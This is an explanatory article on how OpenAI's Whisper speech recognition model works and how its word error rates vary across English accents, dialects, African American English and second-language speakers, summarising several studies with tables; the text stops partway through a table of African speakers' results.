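# How Whisper's speech recognition accuracy varies with accent and speaking style in English

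## How Whisper transcribes speech and how its errors are counted

Whisper is an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, which turns recorded speech into text. OpenAI released it in September 2022 and put the code and trained models online for anyone to run or modify. It is still widely used. One version alone, OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, had about 7.8 million downloads in a single month on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

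How many English words Whisper gets wrong depends a good deal on the speaker's accent and first language, and on whether the speaker is reading aloud or chatting with a friend. To understand the figures, a reader needs to know roughly how the model works and exactly how researchers count its mistakes.

### From sound to text

Suppose someone records the sentence "she called her brother from the train station". Whisper handles 30 seconds of sound at a time, so the software first pads this short clip with silence to that length. It then converts the sound into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers with time along one side and frequency along the other. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, specifies 80 frequency bands and 25-millisecond slices of sound that start 10 milliseconds apart. The software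 records the energy in each band for each slice, so 30 seconds of audio becomes 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. "Mel" refers to the spacing of the bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. "Log" means the numbers are logarithms of the energy, so quiet sounds still register.

Nothing in this step favours one accent over another. A Glasgow vowel and a Texas vowel simply leave different patterns in the grid.

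The grid goes into the encoder, the first half of the neural network. Two small layers merge neighbouring columns and halve their number, which leaves 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. These then pass through a stack of Transformer blocks, the network design behind most current language models. Self-attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, lets each position use information from every other, so the numbers for the vowel in "called" can reflect the sounds around it and the speaker's voice across the whole clip. The encoder outputs a list of vectors that describe the audio but contain no words yet.

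The second half of the network, the decoder, produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It starts from a few special markers for the language (English) and the task (transcription rather than translation). If the user has not specified the language, Whisper predicts it from the audio. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, using both the encoder's description of the sound and the text produced so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the decoder produces an end marker.

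Because of this second input, Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". Once it has written "she called her brother from the train", "station" is a likely next word because it fits the grammar and the situation, even if the speaker pronounced only half of it. This helps with an unfamiliar pronunciation when the sentence is predictable. But relying on plausible wording can also lead the decoder to write something the speaker never said, an error known as hallucination.

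*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) describes older hybrid ASR systems, in which one model turned audio into speech sounds, a second looked those sounds up in a pronunciation dictionary, and a third predicted likely words. Engineers could add accented pronunciations to the dictionary. Whisper has no pronunciation dictionary, so it learns the different ways people say a word like "brother" only from the recordings in its training data.

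Whisper transcribes recordings longer than 30 seconds by sliding its window along the audio. It predicts timestamps as well as words, and the last timestamp determines where the next window begins. The software can also give the decoder the text from one window as context for the next, so a mistake in one window can cause errors in the one after it. As one of several safeguards, Radford and colleagues made the software decode a window again, with more randomness in the choice of tokens, if the decoder's average confidence falls below a threshold or the text is so repetitive that it compresses unusually well.

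### What OpenAI trained it on

OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts collected from the internet. Nobody checked most of the transcripts by hand, which is why the paper's title includes the phrase "weak supervision". About 117,000 hours were speech in 96 languages other than English with transcripts in the same language, and another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English translations. That leaves roughly 438,000 hours of English speech with English transcripts.

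OpenAI filtered the collection. Other ASR systems produced many of the transcripts on the web, and Radford and colleagues wanted to keep Whisper from learning to imitate their output. They wrote rules to detect these transcripts by signs such as text entirely in capitals or without a single comma. They also trained an early model, looked at the sources on which it made the most errors and removed the bad ones by hand. A separate language detector checked that each recording was in the same language as its transcript.

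Radford and colleagues found that the detector had mistaken a lot of English for Welsh. It had classed 9,000 hours of the data as Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, and most of this was English speech with English captions. They do not say what kind of English it was, and they break the training data down by language, not accent. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say how many hours of Scottish, Indian or Nigerian English Whisper was trained on. Radford and colleagues do say that the data came mainly from "English-centric parts of the internet".

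OpenAI trained later versions of Whisper, or checkpoints, differently. Mintlify's *Model card*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation, lists release dates of December 2022 for large-v2 and November 2023 for large-v3. For large-v2, OpenAI trained the largest model for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and added techniques to reduce memorisation of the training examples. According to OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* documentation, large-v3 was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. Its spectrogram also has 128 frequency bands, up from 80. OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide range of languages.

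OpenAI worked hard to remove machine-made transcripts from the first version's training data, but it used large-v2 to generate 4 million hours of them for large-v3. If large-v2 regularly misheard a particular accent, its errors could have entered large-v3's training data.

The models come in several sizes. A parameter is a number adjusted during training, and a block is one layer of the Transformer stack.

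| Checkpoint | Parameters | Encoder blocks | Decoder blocks | English-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 4 | 4 | yes |
| base | 74 million | 6 | 6 | yes |
| small | 244 million | 12 | 12 | yes |
| medium | 769 million | 24 | 24 | yes |
| large, large-v2, large-v3 | 1,550 million | 32 | 32 | no |
| large-v3-turbo | 809 million | 32 | 4 | no |

The turbo model is large-v3 with most of its decoder removed and some further training. It runs about eight times as fast as the large model with slightly lower accuracy, and it is the default in OpenAI's *Whisper* code on GitHub. The English-only models tend to do better on English than the multilingual models of the same size, especially at the two smallest sizes. Results reported for "Whisper" are hard to interpret when a study doesn't name the checkpoint.

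OpenAI has since also used the Whisper name for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, a paid streaming service announced in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). It is not one of the open checkpoints in the table, which outside researchers can download, inspect and test. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026), a guide for paying customers who want to move to its newer models.

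### Counting errors

To score a transcript, researchers compare it with a reference, usually a careful human transcription or the text that the speaker read aloud. Software lines up the two word by word and sorts the result into hits (H), substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). The standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + H)

The denominator is the number of words in the reference. Match error rate (MER) puts the insertions into the denominator too:

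MER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + H + I)

Take the earlier sentence, and suppose that the output is "she called a brother from the the train".

| Reference | she | called | her | brother | from | the | – | train | station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | called | a | brother | from | the | the | train | – |
| Result | hit | hit | substitution | hit | hit | hit | insertion | hit | deletion |

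There are three errors and eight reference words, so WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. The alignment has nine columns, so MER is 3/9, or 33.3%. (One could also line up the last words so that "train" became "the" and "station" became "train". That makes three substitutions and leaves WER unchanged, but MER rises to 3/8. The alignment with more hits is the sensible one.)

WER and MER barely differ on a good transcript, but they diverge when a system inserts many words. McGuire borrows an example from a 2004 paper by Morris and colleagues, in which one system outputs one wrong word for every word spoken and another outputs two. The first has a WER of 100% and the second 200%, though both are equally useless to the reader, and both have an MER of 100%. WER can exceed 100% in practice too. Radford and colleagues measured a WER of 121% for large-v2 on Shona, a language of Zimbabwe. McGuire prefers MER because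 a few such transcripts can raise a group's average WER. However, WER tracks the work of correcting the text by hand. Most studies of accent use WER, and their percentages should not be compared with MER percentages.

Both measures give every mistake the same weight. Writing "a" for "her" counts as much as omitting the word "station", or omitting "not" from a witness statement.

Strict error counts also include differences that no reader would call mistakes. If the reference is "She paid ten thousand dollars, um, for the colour printer" and the output is "She paid $10,000 for the color printer", a strict count finds two substitutions and three deletions in ten words, a WER of 50%. Researchers therefore apply text normalisation first, using a program to rewrite both texts in one standard form. OpenAI's normaliser strips most punctuation, deletes fillers such as "um" and "uh", expands contractions,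 turns number words into digits and converts British spellings into American ones. After that, the two versions are identical and the WER is zero.

Radford and colleagues found that normalisation cut the WER by up to half on several datasets. Because they had developed their normaliser by looking at Whisper's output, they also compared it with an independent one. The two gave similar results on most datasets, but on three of them their normaliser lowered Whisper's WER more than that of rival systems.

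Hesitation complicates comparisons between speakers. The normaliser removes "um" but leaves in repetitions ("the the train") and false starts. If a human transcriber wrote those down and Whisper left them out, each one counts as a deletion. McGuire notes that people speaking a second language tend to hesitate more, so part of their higher error rate may come from Whisper leaving out hesitations rather than failing to recognise their words.

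Decoding settings also affect WER. With the simplest method, in which the software always takes the most probable token, Radford and colleagues measured a WER of 22.0% on long interviews with African American speakers. With all their safeguards on, the same model scored 19.1%. On TED talks, the improvement was less than half a percentage point. Two careful studies of the same checkpoint can therefore report different gaps between speakers if their decoding settings differ.

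### Comparing groups of speakers

There are several ways to compare error rates between groups. The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' error rates in percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the lower rate. The max/min ratio is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 means parity. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the absolute gap is 5 points, the relative gap is 100% and the ratio is 2. If a better model reduced the rates to 2% and 5%, the absolute gap would shrink to 3 points but the ratio would rise to 2.5, so a claim of progress can depend on the measure used.

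An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including its sounds, rhythm and melody. Everyone has one. A variety is a form of English that a community shares, such as Scottish or Nigerian English, and it may have its own accent, words and grammar. Any of these differences can cause ASR errors. For example, many Scots say "the car needs washed". If Whisper writes "the car needs washing", it may have recognised every sound correctly and then produced the more common phrase, but this still counts as one substitution.

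First-language (L1) English speakers, usually called native speakers, learned English first. Second-language (L2) English speakers learned another language first. Speech recognition studies often reduce this distinction to native versus non-native.

Indian and Nigerian English do not fit that division well. English is an official language in both countries, and millions of people there use it daily at school and at work. Many of them learned another language first, which makes them L2 speakers by the definition above. But they often learned English young, from other Indians or Nigerians, and they follow settled local norms rather than working towards an American accent. Others in both countries grew up with English as a first language and have much the same accent as the L2 speakers around them.

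Researchers classify these speakers differently. McGuire tested recordings of 24 people and counted the four whose first language was Hindi as non-native, alongside speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. The AfriSpeech dataset instead groups African-accented English from 13 countries under more than 120 accent labels. An average for "non-native speakers" may therefore combine a lifelong user of Indian English with someone who learned English as an adult in Seoul, so figures for a named variety or first language are more informative.

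### The claim that Whisper is robust to accents

When it launched Whisper in 2022, OpenAI wrote that training on such a large and varied dataset "leads to improved robustness to accents, background noise and technical language". This claim is relative to other systems, and the paper supports it with a good test. Radford and colleagues compared large-v2 with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model trained for the task on audiobook recordings. On clean audiobook speech, both had a WER of 2.7%. On other datasets, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. For volunteers reading sentences aloud in the Common Voice collection, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 29.9% and large-v2 had 9.0%. For the interviews with African American speakers, this time cut into short clips, the rates were 35.6% and 16.2%.

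Whisper was much better than its predecessor on speech that does not sound like an audiobook. These results are little help in judging whether it serves different speakers equally well, because a model can be more accurate than others on every accent and still make three times as many errors on one accent as on another. The gap between the 2.7% and 16.2% error rates combines the effects of accent, grammar and speaking style, since it compares professional-sounding reading with informal interviews. Radford and colleagues also found that professional human transcribers were only a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper on 25 varied recordings, but they did not break that result down by accent either.

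OpenAI's page for the turbo model repeats the claim of improved robustness but, two paragraphs later, warns of "disparate performance on different accents and dialects". The claim has spread more widely than the warning. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, still calls Whisper robust to different accents and speaking styles and attributes this to its vast training data. OpenAI's announcement of its newer paid models, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, similarly advertises more accurate transcripts across accents.

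Soon after the launch, outside researchers began to check the claim by comparing speakers with one another. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* (2023) compared native English accents with each other and with non-native accents. Hugging Face's *How biased is Whisper?* tested a range of Whisper models on AfriSpeech and EdAcc, two collections of accented English.

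## Accuracy on native accents of English

Graham and Roll found that Whisper is more accurate on American accents than on British or Australian ones (*Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, *JASA Express Letters*, 2024). Their study compared accents, first languages and speaking styles. Whisper was about as accurate on Canadian accents as on American ones. It was more accurate on native accents overall than on non-native ones, and on read speech than on conversation, though the effect of speaking style varied with the speaker's gender. In their 2023 preprint, they grouped the accents slightly differently, reporting higher accuracy on North American accents than on British and Irish ones.

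*Connecting the Dots*, a comparison of 16 ASR systems by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, used recordings from the Speech Accent Archive. Everyone in the archive reads the same 69-word passage, so differences in vocabulary cannot affect the results. But the passage is so short that one wrong word changes a speaker's WER by about 1.4 percentage points, and the recordings vary in quality because many different researchers made them.

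*Does ChatGPT and Whisper Make Humanoid Robots More Relatable?* (2024) compared three speech-to-text services, Whisper and two from Google. Among speakers from English-speaking countries, Americans again had the lowest WER with all three. With the Google services, however, British speakers had the highest error rates of any accent, native or not, at 33.8% and 55.3%. Rates that high for native speakers suggest a problem with the recordings, so these results add little.

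### Why Australians do better in Common Voice

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates for each accent and found a different ranking. The study tested nine ASR models, three of them Whisper checkpoints, on Common Voice 24, a release of the collection in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences on their own computers or phones and choose a label for their accent. The table gives the WER for each label, with the older wav2vec 2.0 model for comparison.

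| Accent label | Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper small | Whisper medium | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 99 | 11.8% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Australia | 98 | 13.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| US | 1,193 | 16.4% | 11.5% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| England | 381 | 16.5% | 13.1% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| African | 51 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Indian | 511 | 25.2% | 17.6% | 13.2% | 19.0% |

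Large-v3 had a WER of 5.2% for Australians and 7.5% for Americans, the reverse of the order Graham and Roll found. Its WER was nearly the same for speakers from the US and England. Ginjala and colleagues randomly resampled the recordings 200 times to estimate 95% confidence intervals, which were 6.7% to 8.5% for the US and 6.5% to 9.2% for England. British spellings were not counted as errors, because the researchers used OpenAI's normaliser, which converts them to American ones.

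All nine models made fewer errors on the Australian and Canadian recordings than on the American ones. Even wav2vec 2.0 did, although it learned to transcribe from American audiobook readers and has no language model. The most likely explanation is that the Australian recordings were easier, so Whisper is unlikely to handle Australian vowels better than American ones.

The accent labels could be part of the reason. Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) criticise Common Voice's self-reported accents as imprecise in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*. Someone who grew up in Manila and learned English from American teachers might choose the US label, and so might a Texan or a speaker of African American English. American English is by far the most common accent in the collection, as Metzger and colleagues note, so the US group is probably much more mixed than the Australian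 one.

The volunteers also read different sentences. Common Voice takes many of its sentences from Wikipedia, and some are full of names. One volunteer had to read "playing the 3 year old Kimberley Macdonald". A transcript with "Kimberly McDonald" would contain two errors, whatever the speaker's accent. Microphones differ too, and speech recorded on a headset in a quiet room is easier for any recogniser to transcribe than speech recorded on a laptop across a table.

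A few fluent volunteers with good microphones could account for the gap between 5.2% and 7.5%, because the Australian sample is so small. The Indian-accented recordings average about ten words each. If the 98 Australian recordings are of similar length, they contain only about 1,000 words in total, and the gap is about 23 words.

Common Voice is therefore weak evidence against Graham and Roll's finding about Australians. It is more useful as an indication of scale. When people from these four countries read a sentence aloud, large-v3 gets between one word in 28 wrong (Canada) and one in 13 (England). The highest error rate is 2.1 times the lowest, but the difference is only about 4 percentage points.

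Error rates under the African and Indian labels are much higher. Both labels mix L1 and L2 speakers, and "African" covers a continent with only 51 recordings, so its confidence interval is wide (6.5% to 21.8%). The interval for Indian speakers is even wider (9.5% to 43.5%) because large-v3 sometimes adds invented or repeated text to their transcripts. The smaller medium model mostly avoids this and has a WER of 13.2% for Indian speakers.

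Whisper's accuracy also varies among native accents of English. Sanabria and colleagues recorded pairs of friends on video calls and asked them about their first languages, where they had lived and how they would describe their accents. A linguist then standardised the descriptions. To compare native varieties, the researchers used only the calls in which both friends spoke the same one. Whisper's large model did reasonably well on US, Southern British, South African and Irish speakers, but its error rates exceeded 20% to 30% on varieties such as Jamaican and Nigerian English, according to a summary in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026). Its results were still more even across accents than those of wav2vec 2.0.

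### Regional accents in Britain and Ireland

The "England" label in Common Voice covers speakers from both London and Newcastle, so an average for that label can hide large differences between regional accents. In *Language variation and algorithmic bias* (2022), Nina Markl tested commercial ASR systems on regional varieties of British English. According to Serditova and Tang's summary, error rates were higher for speakers from Scotland and the north of England than for speakers from the south, and Newcastle was among the most difficult accents.

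Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, tested Whisper large-v3 on about five hours of calls to each of two Scottish charities. The word error rate (WER) was 33.6% for calls to an advice service in the north-east and 22.2% for calls to a housing association in the south-east. The same model had a WER of 3.64% on a public collection of people from across the British Isles reading aloud into a studio microphone.

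Accent alone cannot account for the ninefold difference between the charity calls and the studio recordings, because the studio collection includes Scottish readers too, alongside Irish, Welsh, northern, Midlands and southern ones. The charity calls are conversations over phone and internet lines, often about benefits and tenancies. Torgbi and colleagues also point out that the studio recordings may have been in Whisper's training data, since anyone can download them. The proportion of Scottish speakers does not explain why the north-eastern calls were so much harder than the south-eastern ones either. Scottish speakers made up 78% of callers and 94% of advisers in the north-east, and 93% and 81% in the south-east. The north-eastern dialect may be harder for Whisper, or the calls may have been of worse quality.

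Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems, including several versions of Whisper, on the same British Isles collection and found the highest WER for Irish speakers. Averaged over all the systems, the WER for Irish speakers was about 9 percentage points higher than for southern English readers, and the gap has not closed steadily over time. This average includes systems much weaker than large-v3. A model with a WER of 3.64% on the whole collection can hardly have a 9-point gap on a large part of it.

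Accuracy also depends on how strongly someone speaks the local variety. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, a general study of speech-to-text software, found that speaking speed affected accuracy most. But at similar speeds, speakers of marginalised varieties still got worse transcripts than other speakers, and those who used more features of their accent did worse than those who used fewer. Slowing down didn't reliably help them.

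Serditova and Tang examined individual transcription errors in interviews with 83 people from the Newcastle area, whose variety of English is often called Geordie. They transcribed the interviews with Rev AI, a commercial service, in its UK English setting, and the average WER was 31.95%. They chose Rev AI because it performed best of four systems in preliminary tests. Another of the four was CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, so there is little reason to think that Whisper would have done better.

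Two people trained in phonetics listened to the audio and classified 3,005 errors that they could trace to the dialect. They left out errors caused by noise or by people talking over each other, so the percentages below are shares of dialect errors rather than of all Rev AI errors.

| Source of the error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8% | "like" became "lake" |
| Local vocabulary | 19.6% | words such as "bairn" (child) |
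| Replacement with a standard form | 9.8% | "me life" became "my life" |
| Grammar | 7.8% | forms such as "they've broke it" |

Spelling and missing plural endings made up the rest. The replacements resemble the earlier example of "the car needs washed", since Rev AI may have recognised the sounds correctly. Changing "me life" to "my life" would be harmless in subtitles, but it would be a serious error in a transcript for a linguist studying the dialect or a court that needs a person's exact words.

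Vowels caused most of the pronunciation errors. In Newcastle the vowel of "like" can sound close to the "ay" of "lake", and Rev AI also turned "my" into "may" and "reminded" into "remained". Many northern speakers, unlike southerners, use the same vowel in "cut" and "put". Rev AI wrote "soon" when Newcastle speakers said "son" and "could" when they said "cut". Glottalisation was another common problem. This is when a speaker closes the vocal cords while making a *p*, *t* or *k*, so the consonant seems to catch in the throat.

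### How a vowel shift becomes a transcription error

A similar problem affects the American South, where linguists have described the changes in unusual detail. For *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai and colleagues (2025) recorded people from Appalachian eastern Tennessee and compared them with people from central Pennsylvania, which is also in Appalachia but outside the South. Everyone read a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in phonetics. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, an ASR tool for linguists that uses a statistical method older than neural networks like Whisper.

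Lai and colleagues counted wrong vowels rather than wrong words. DARLA made more errors on the Tennessee speakers, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of those speakers' vowel errors to the Southern Vowel Shift.

The Southern Vowel Shift is a chain of changes in how people pronounce several vowels. A vowel's sound depends mainly on two resonances of the mouth and throat, which appear as bands of energy in a spectrogram. The lower resonance rises in frequency as the tongue drops, and the higher one rises as the tongue moves forward. Vowels can therefore be placed on a map whose axes are the tongue's height and how far forward it sits. Speakers with the shift have moved several vowels to new places on this map.

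The chain usually starts with the vowel of "ride". Most Americans begin it with the tongue low and then glide upwards, but many Southerners drop the glide, so "ride" sounds roughly like "rahd". The vowel of "raid" then moves into the space this leaves, starting lower and further back than elsewhere. At its most extreme, "raid" sounds much like other Americans' "ride". The short vowels of "bed" and "bid" move up and forward and often split in two, so "bed" can sound like "bay-ud" and "bid" like "bee-ud".

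Southerners with this vowel shift pronounce all these words differently from one another, and other Southerners understand them without effort. Software makes mistakes when it has learned which resonances go with which vowels from people who don't have the shift. The resonances in a Tennessee speaker's "raid" match those people's vowel in "ride", so the software identifies the wrong vowel.

No single correction would fix this for every accent, because the Newcastle pronunciation of "like" resembles "lake", while the Southern Vowel Shift makes "lake" resemble "like". A recogniser has to infer the speaker's accent from the rest of the recording, as human listeners quickly do. Whisper is better equipped to do this than DARLA because it can use the speaker's other vowels and the wording of the sentence. The 50.2% figure therefore cannot be assumed to apply to Whisper, although the ambiguity is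 the same.

DARLA was also a weak system. In *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), an earlier study of Appalachian speakers, its WER was 59.5% for those with Southern accents and 47.2% for those with Midland accents, which are found just north of the South. Two measures of speech rhythm did not predict which speakers had more errors. Speakers whose vowels were further apart in the vowel space tended to have fewer errors, especially in the Midland group.

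### African American English

African American English is a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. Many Black Americans speak it, though not all of them and not all the time. The best-known study of ASR accuracy for its speakers is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) by Koenecke and colleagues. They ran more than 2,000 matched stretches of speech from interviews with Black and White Americans through five commercial systems, and the average WER for Black speakers was nearly double that for White speakers.

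Koenecke and colleagues then compared identical phrases spoken by both groups and found that the gap was just as large. Since the words were the same, neither vocabulary nor grammar could explain it, and they concluded that the main problem was how the systems modelled sound.

This was two years before Whisper, but Whisper has shown the same problem. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Stanford tested Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on podcast material. Speech Technology's *Minorities More Vulnerable to Speech Recognition Inaccuracy* reports that all three models were significantly more accurate on Standard American English than on African American English.

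Ginjala and colleagues got a more encouraging result for large-v3 on Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which people in the US read the same prompted sentences and state their ethnicity. The table compares Whisper with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer model that uses a large language model as its decoder.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
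| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

The small Whisper model comes close to the doubling of error rates for Black speakers that Koenecke and colleagues found. Large-v3 has a gap of less than one percentage point and is the only one of the nine models whose 95% confidence intervals overlap (9.6% to 10.8% for Black speakers, 8.2% to 10.6% for White speakers).

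This may not mean that the racial gap in Whisper has closed, because the error rate for White speakers is suspiciously high. It is nearly three times the 3.3% that large-v3 achieved for Asian speakers reading the same sentences. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of only 2.8% on the same White speakers, so their recordings are evidently not hard to transcribe. Something about the recordings causes trouble for Whisper, but it isn't making up words, since insertions account for well under one percentage point of the errors. Fixing the problem could make large-v3 more accurate overall but less equal. For example, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes fewer errors than large-v3 on Black speakers too, yet its ratio is far worse.

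Fair-Speech also differs from the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used because its speakers read prompts aloud. They may keep their accent, but they have little opportunity to use their own grammar. A Black speaker who would say "she happy" to a friend will read "she is happy" if that is the prompt. Ethnicity is also only a rough guide to how someone talks. The Fair-Speech result therefore cannot show that the gap has closed in ordinary speech.

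*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines how grammar, as well as pronunciation, contributes to recognition errors. It analyzes two features in 10,036 short stretches of interview speech from 223 African American speakers. In consonant cluster reduction, speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so "test" becomes "tes'". This is common in African American English but also occurs in many other varieties, especially before another consonant. The null copula is the omission of "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "she happy". Mojarad and Tang tested two wav2vec 2.0 models, two versions of an older hybrid system called Kaldi, and Whisper's tiny English-only model.

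The missing verb raised the WER more than the missing consonant did. This could be because a recogniser may add the verb. If it transcribes "she happy" as "she is happy", the extra word alone gives a WER of 50%, and the WER is higher still if the missing verb also causes errors in neighbouring words. A reduced cluster mainly affected the word that contained it. Its effect on the WER of the whole utterance was small, and statistically significant in only one of the wav2vec 2.0 models.

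The effect of reducing consonant clusters may be larger than measured. Mojarad and Tang used software to decide whether each speaker had dropped the consonant. When they checked about 2,700 cases by hand, the software agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other only 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other in just 60% of cases. A speaker can half-pronounce a *t*, which is hard to label as either dropped or pronounced. So many doubtful labels would tend to make any real difference between full and reduced clusters look smaller.

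When both features occurred in the same utterance, their effects added up, but neither clearly made the other worse. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model and the Kaldi system with more training data made fewer errors overall than their counterparts, but the extra errors associated with the two features did not consistently decrease. Mojarad and Tang tested only one size of Whisper, so it is unclear whether the same holds for large-v3.

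## Accuracy on second-language speakers, by first language

Whisper's error rate on second-language English speakers varies with their first language, as expected if pronunciation affects its accuracy. These speakers usually carry some of their first language's sounds into English. Spanish has no words that begin with *st*, so a Spanish speaker may say "estation". Korean has no *f*, so "coffee" can sound close to "copy".

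McGuire's 2025 test is the cleanest evidence because every speaker read the same 100 sentences, which were made up of common words. The test used 24 speakers from L2-ARCTIC, a public collection of accented English, with four speakers for each of six first languages. Four Americans served as a control group. McGuire ran the recordings through five recognisers, including Whisper large-v3, and scored the transcripts by match error rate (MER).

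| First language | Mean MER, Whisper large-v3 | Roughly one error in |
|---|---|---|
| English (US) | 0.7% | 143 words |
| Hindi | 2.1% | 48 words |
| Korean | 3.3% | 30 words |
| Spanish | 4.6% | 22 words |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 21 words |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 19 words |
| Vietnamese | 12.4% | 8 words |

Whisper's error rate averaged 5.4% across the six L2 groups, which McGuire describes as approaching human accuracy. AssemblyAI, a commercial service, averaged 5.6%.

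Whisper made three times as many errors on the Hindi speakers as on the Americans, but the difference is 14 errors per thousand words, which few people dictating an email would notice. On the Vietnamese speakers, it made one error in every eight words. That puts a mistake in most sentences, even though these sentences contain no unusual names or technical terms.

### What four speakers can show

Four hundred recordings per group are enough to measure how well Whisper transcribes the four speakers in that group, but they are much weaker evidence about other people with the same first language. If three of the Vietnamese speakers had an MER of 8% and the fourth had 25.6%, the group average would still be 12.4%, but most of the apparent Vietnamese disadvantage would be due to one speaker.

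The order of the Spanish, Arabic and Chinese groups means very little for the same reason. They are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and replacing one speaker could easily change their order. The gap between the Vietnamese group and the rest is harder to dismiss, but more speakers are needed to confirm it.

The commercial systems ranked the groups in much the same way as Whisper, so a quirk of Whisper's design is an unlikely cause. Either these accents or these particular recordings are hard for recognisers in general. The agreement doesn't make up for the small sample, though, because all five recognisers transcribed the same four people.

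The effect of first language is also hard to separate from that of proficiency. Many Indians use English from childhood, while someone from Hanoi may have started using it daily only after moving abroad. The low error rate for Hindi speakers could reflect that experience as much as the sounds of Hindi. Proficiency affects reading aloud too, because less practised readers hesitate, restart and stress words oddly. The tones of Vietnamese may partly explain the result for its speakers, but Mandarin is also tonal, and Whisper did only slightly worse on the Chinese speakers than on the Spanish and Arabic speakers.

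### Speakers of Indian languages

About 130 million people in India speak English, with many different first languages. To test a wider range of them than McGuire's four Hindi speakers, Javed, Joshi and colleagues (2023) recorded 117 people for *Svarah*. The speakers were all fluent in English and came from 65 districts, with 19 first languages. They read sentences from Wikipedia, answered questions on topics such as cooking and films, and spoke the kind of commands that people give to shopping and payment apps. The comparison group was native English speakers from the Speech Accent Archive.

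| Model | Indian speakers (WER) | Native speakers (WER) | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 7.2% | 1.6% | 5.6 points |
| Whisper medium | 8.3% | 1.7% | 6.6 points |
| Whisper base | 13.6% | 2.9% | 10.7 points |
| NVIDIA Conformer | 14.6% | 1.1% | 13.5 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 24.9% | 3.1% | 21.8 points |

Whisper had the smallest gap of any open model in the test. Even its base version did better on Indian speakers than the NVIDIA model, which beat every version of Whisper on native speakers. Javed and colleagues suggest that Whisper's varied training data explains its smaller gap. The test predates large-v3, so it is now mainly useful as a record of Whisper's lead in 2023.

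Accent can't account for the whole 5.6 points, because the native speakers all read the archive's short passage, while the Indian speakers talked about history and hobbies or recited bank account numbers. Whisper large had a WER of 6.2% on the Wikipedia sentences and 11.2% on the app commands, which included brand names and payment IDs.

Whisper's WER also varied with the speaker's first language, from 4.5% for Maithili to 11.6% for Bodo. The next lowest was 5.3%, for both Hindi and Tamil, and the next highest were 10.1% for Assamese and 9.8% for Nepali. Javed and colleagues place Bodo, Assamese and Nepali in India's north-east, and the other open models were generally less accurate on speakers of these languages too. Language family does not predict these results well. Hindi and Tamil are unrelated but their speakers had the same WER, while speakers of Malayalam, a close relative of Tamil,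 had a WER of 8.1%.

All of these speakers were fluent, so the spread doesn't come simply from mixing beginners with advanced speakers. But the test has only about six people per first language, and the caution about McGuire's groups applies here too.

Whisper's measured error rate on Indian English varies widely between datasets. Large-v3 had an MER of 2.1% on McGuire's Hindi speakers, the earlier large model had a WER of 5.3% on Svarah's Hindi speakers, and large-v3 had a WER of 19.0% on Indian-accented volunteers in Common Voice. According to Ginjala and colleagues, half of the Common Voice errors were added words. The substitution rate was 8.3%, much closer to the Svarah results.

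### African speakers

Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent figures for Africa in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*. They tested 19 systems on several combined collections of African-accented English, including read sentences, medical conversations and parliamentary debates. The table gives the results for large-v3 by country or region.

| Speakers from | WER, Whisper large-v3 |
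|---|---|
| Uganda | 16.2% |
| Kenya | 16.7% |
| South Africa | 19.9% |
| North Africa | 20.7% |
| Rwanda | 21.2% |
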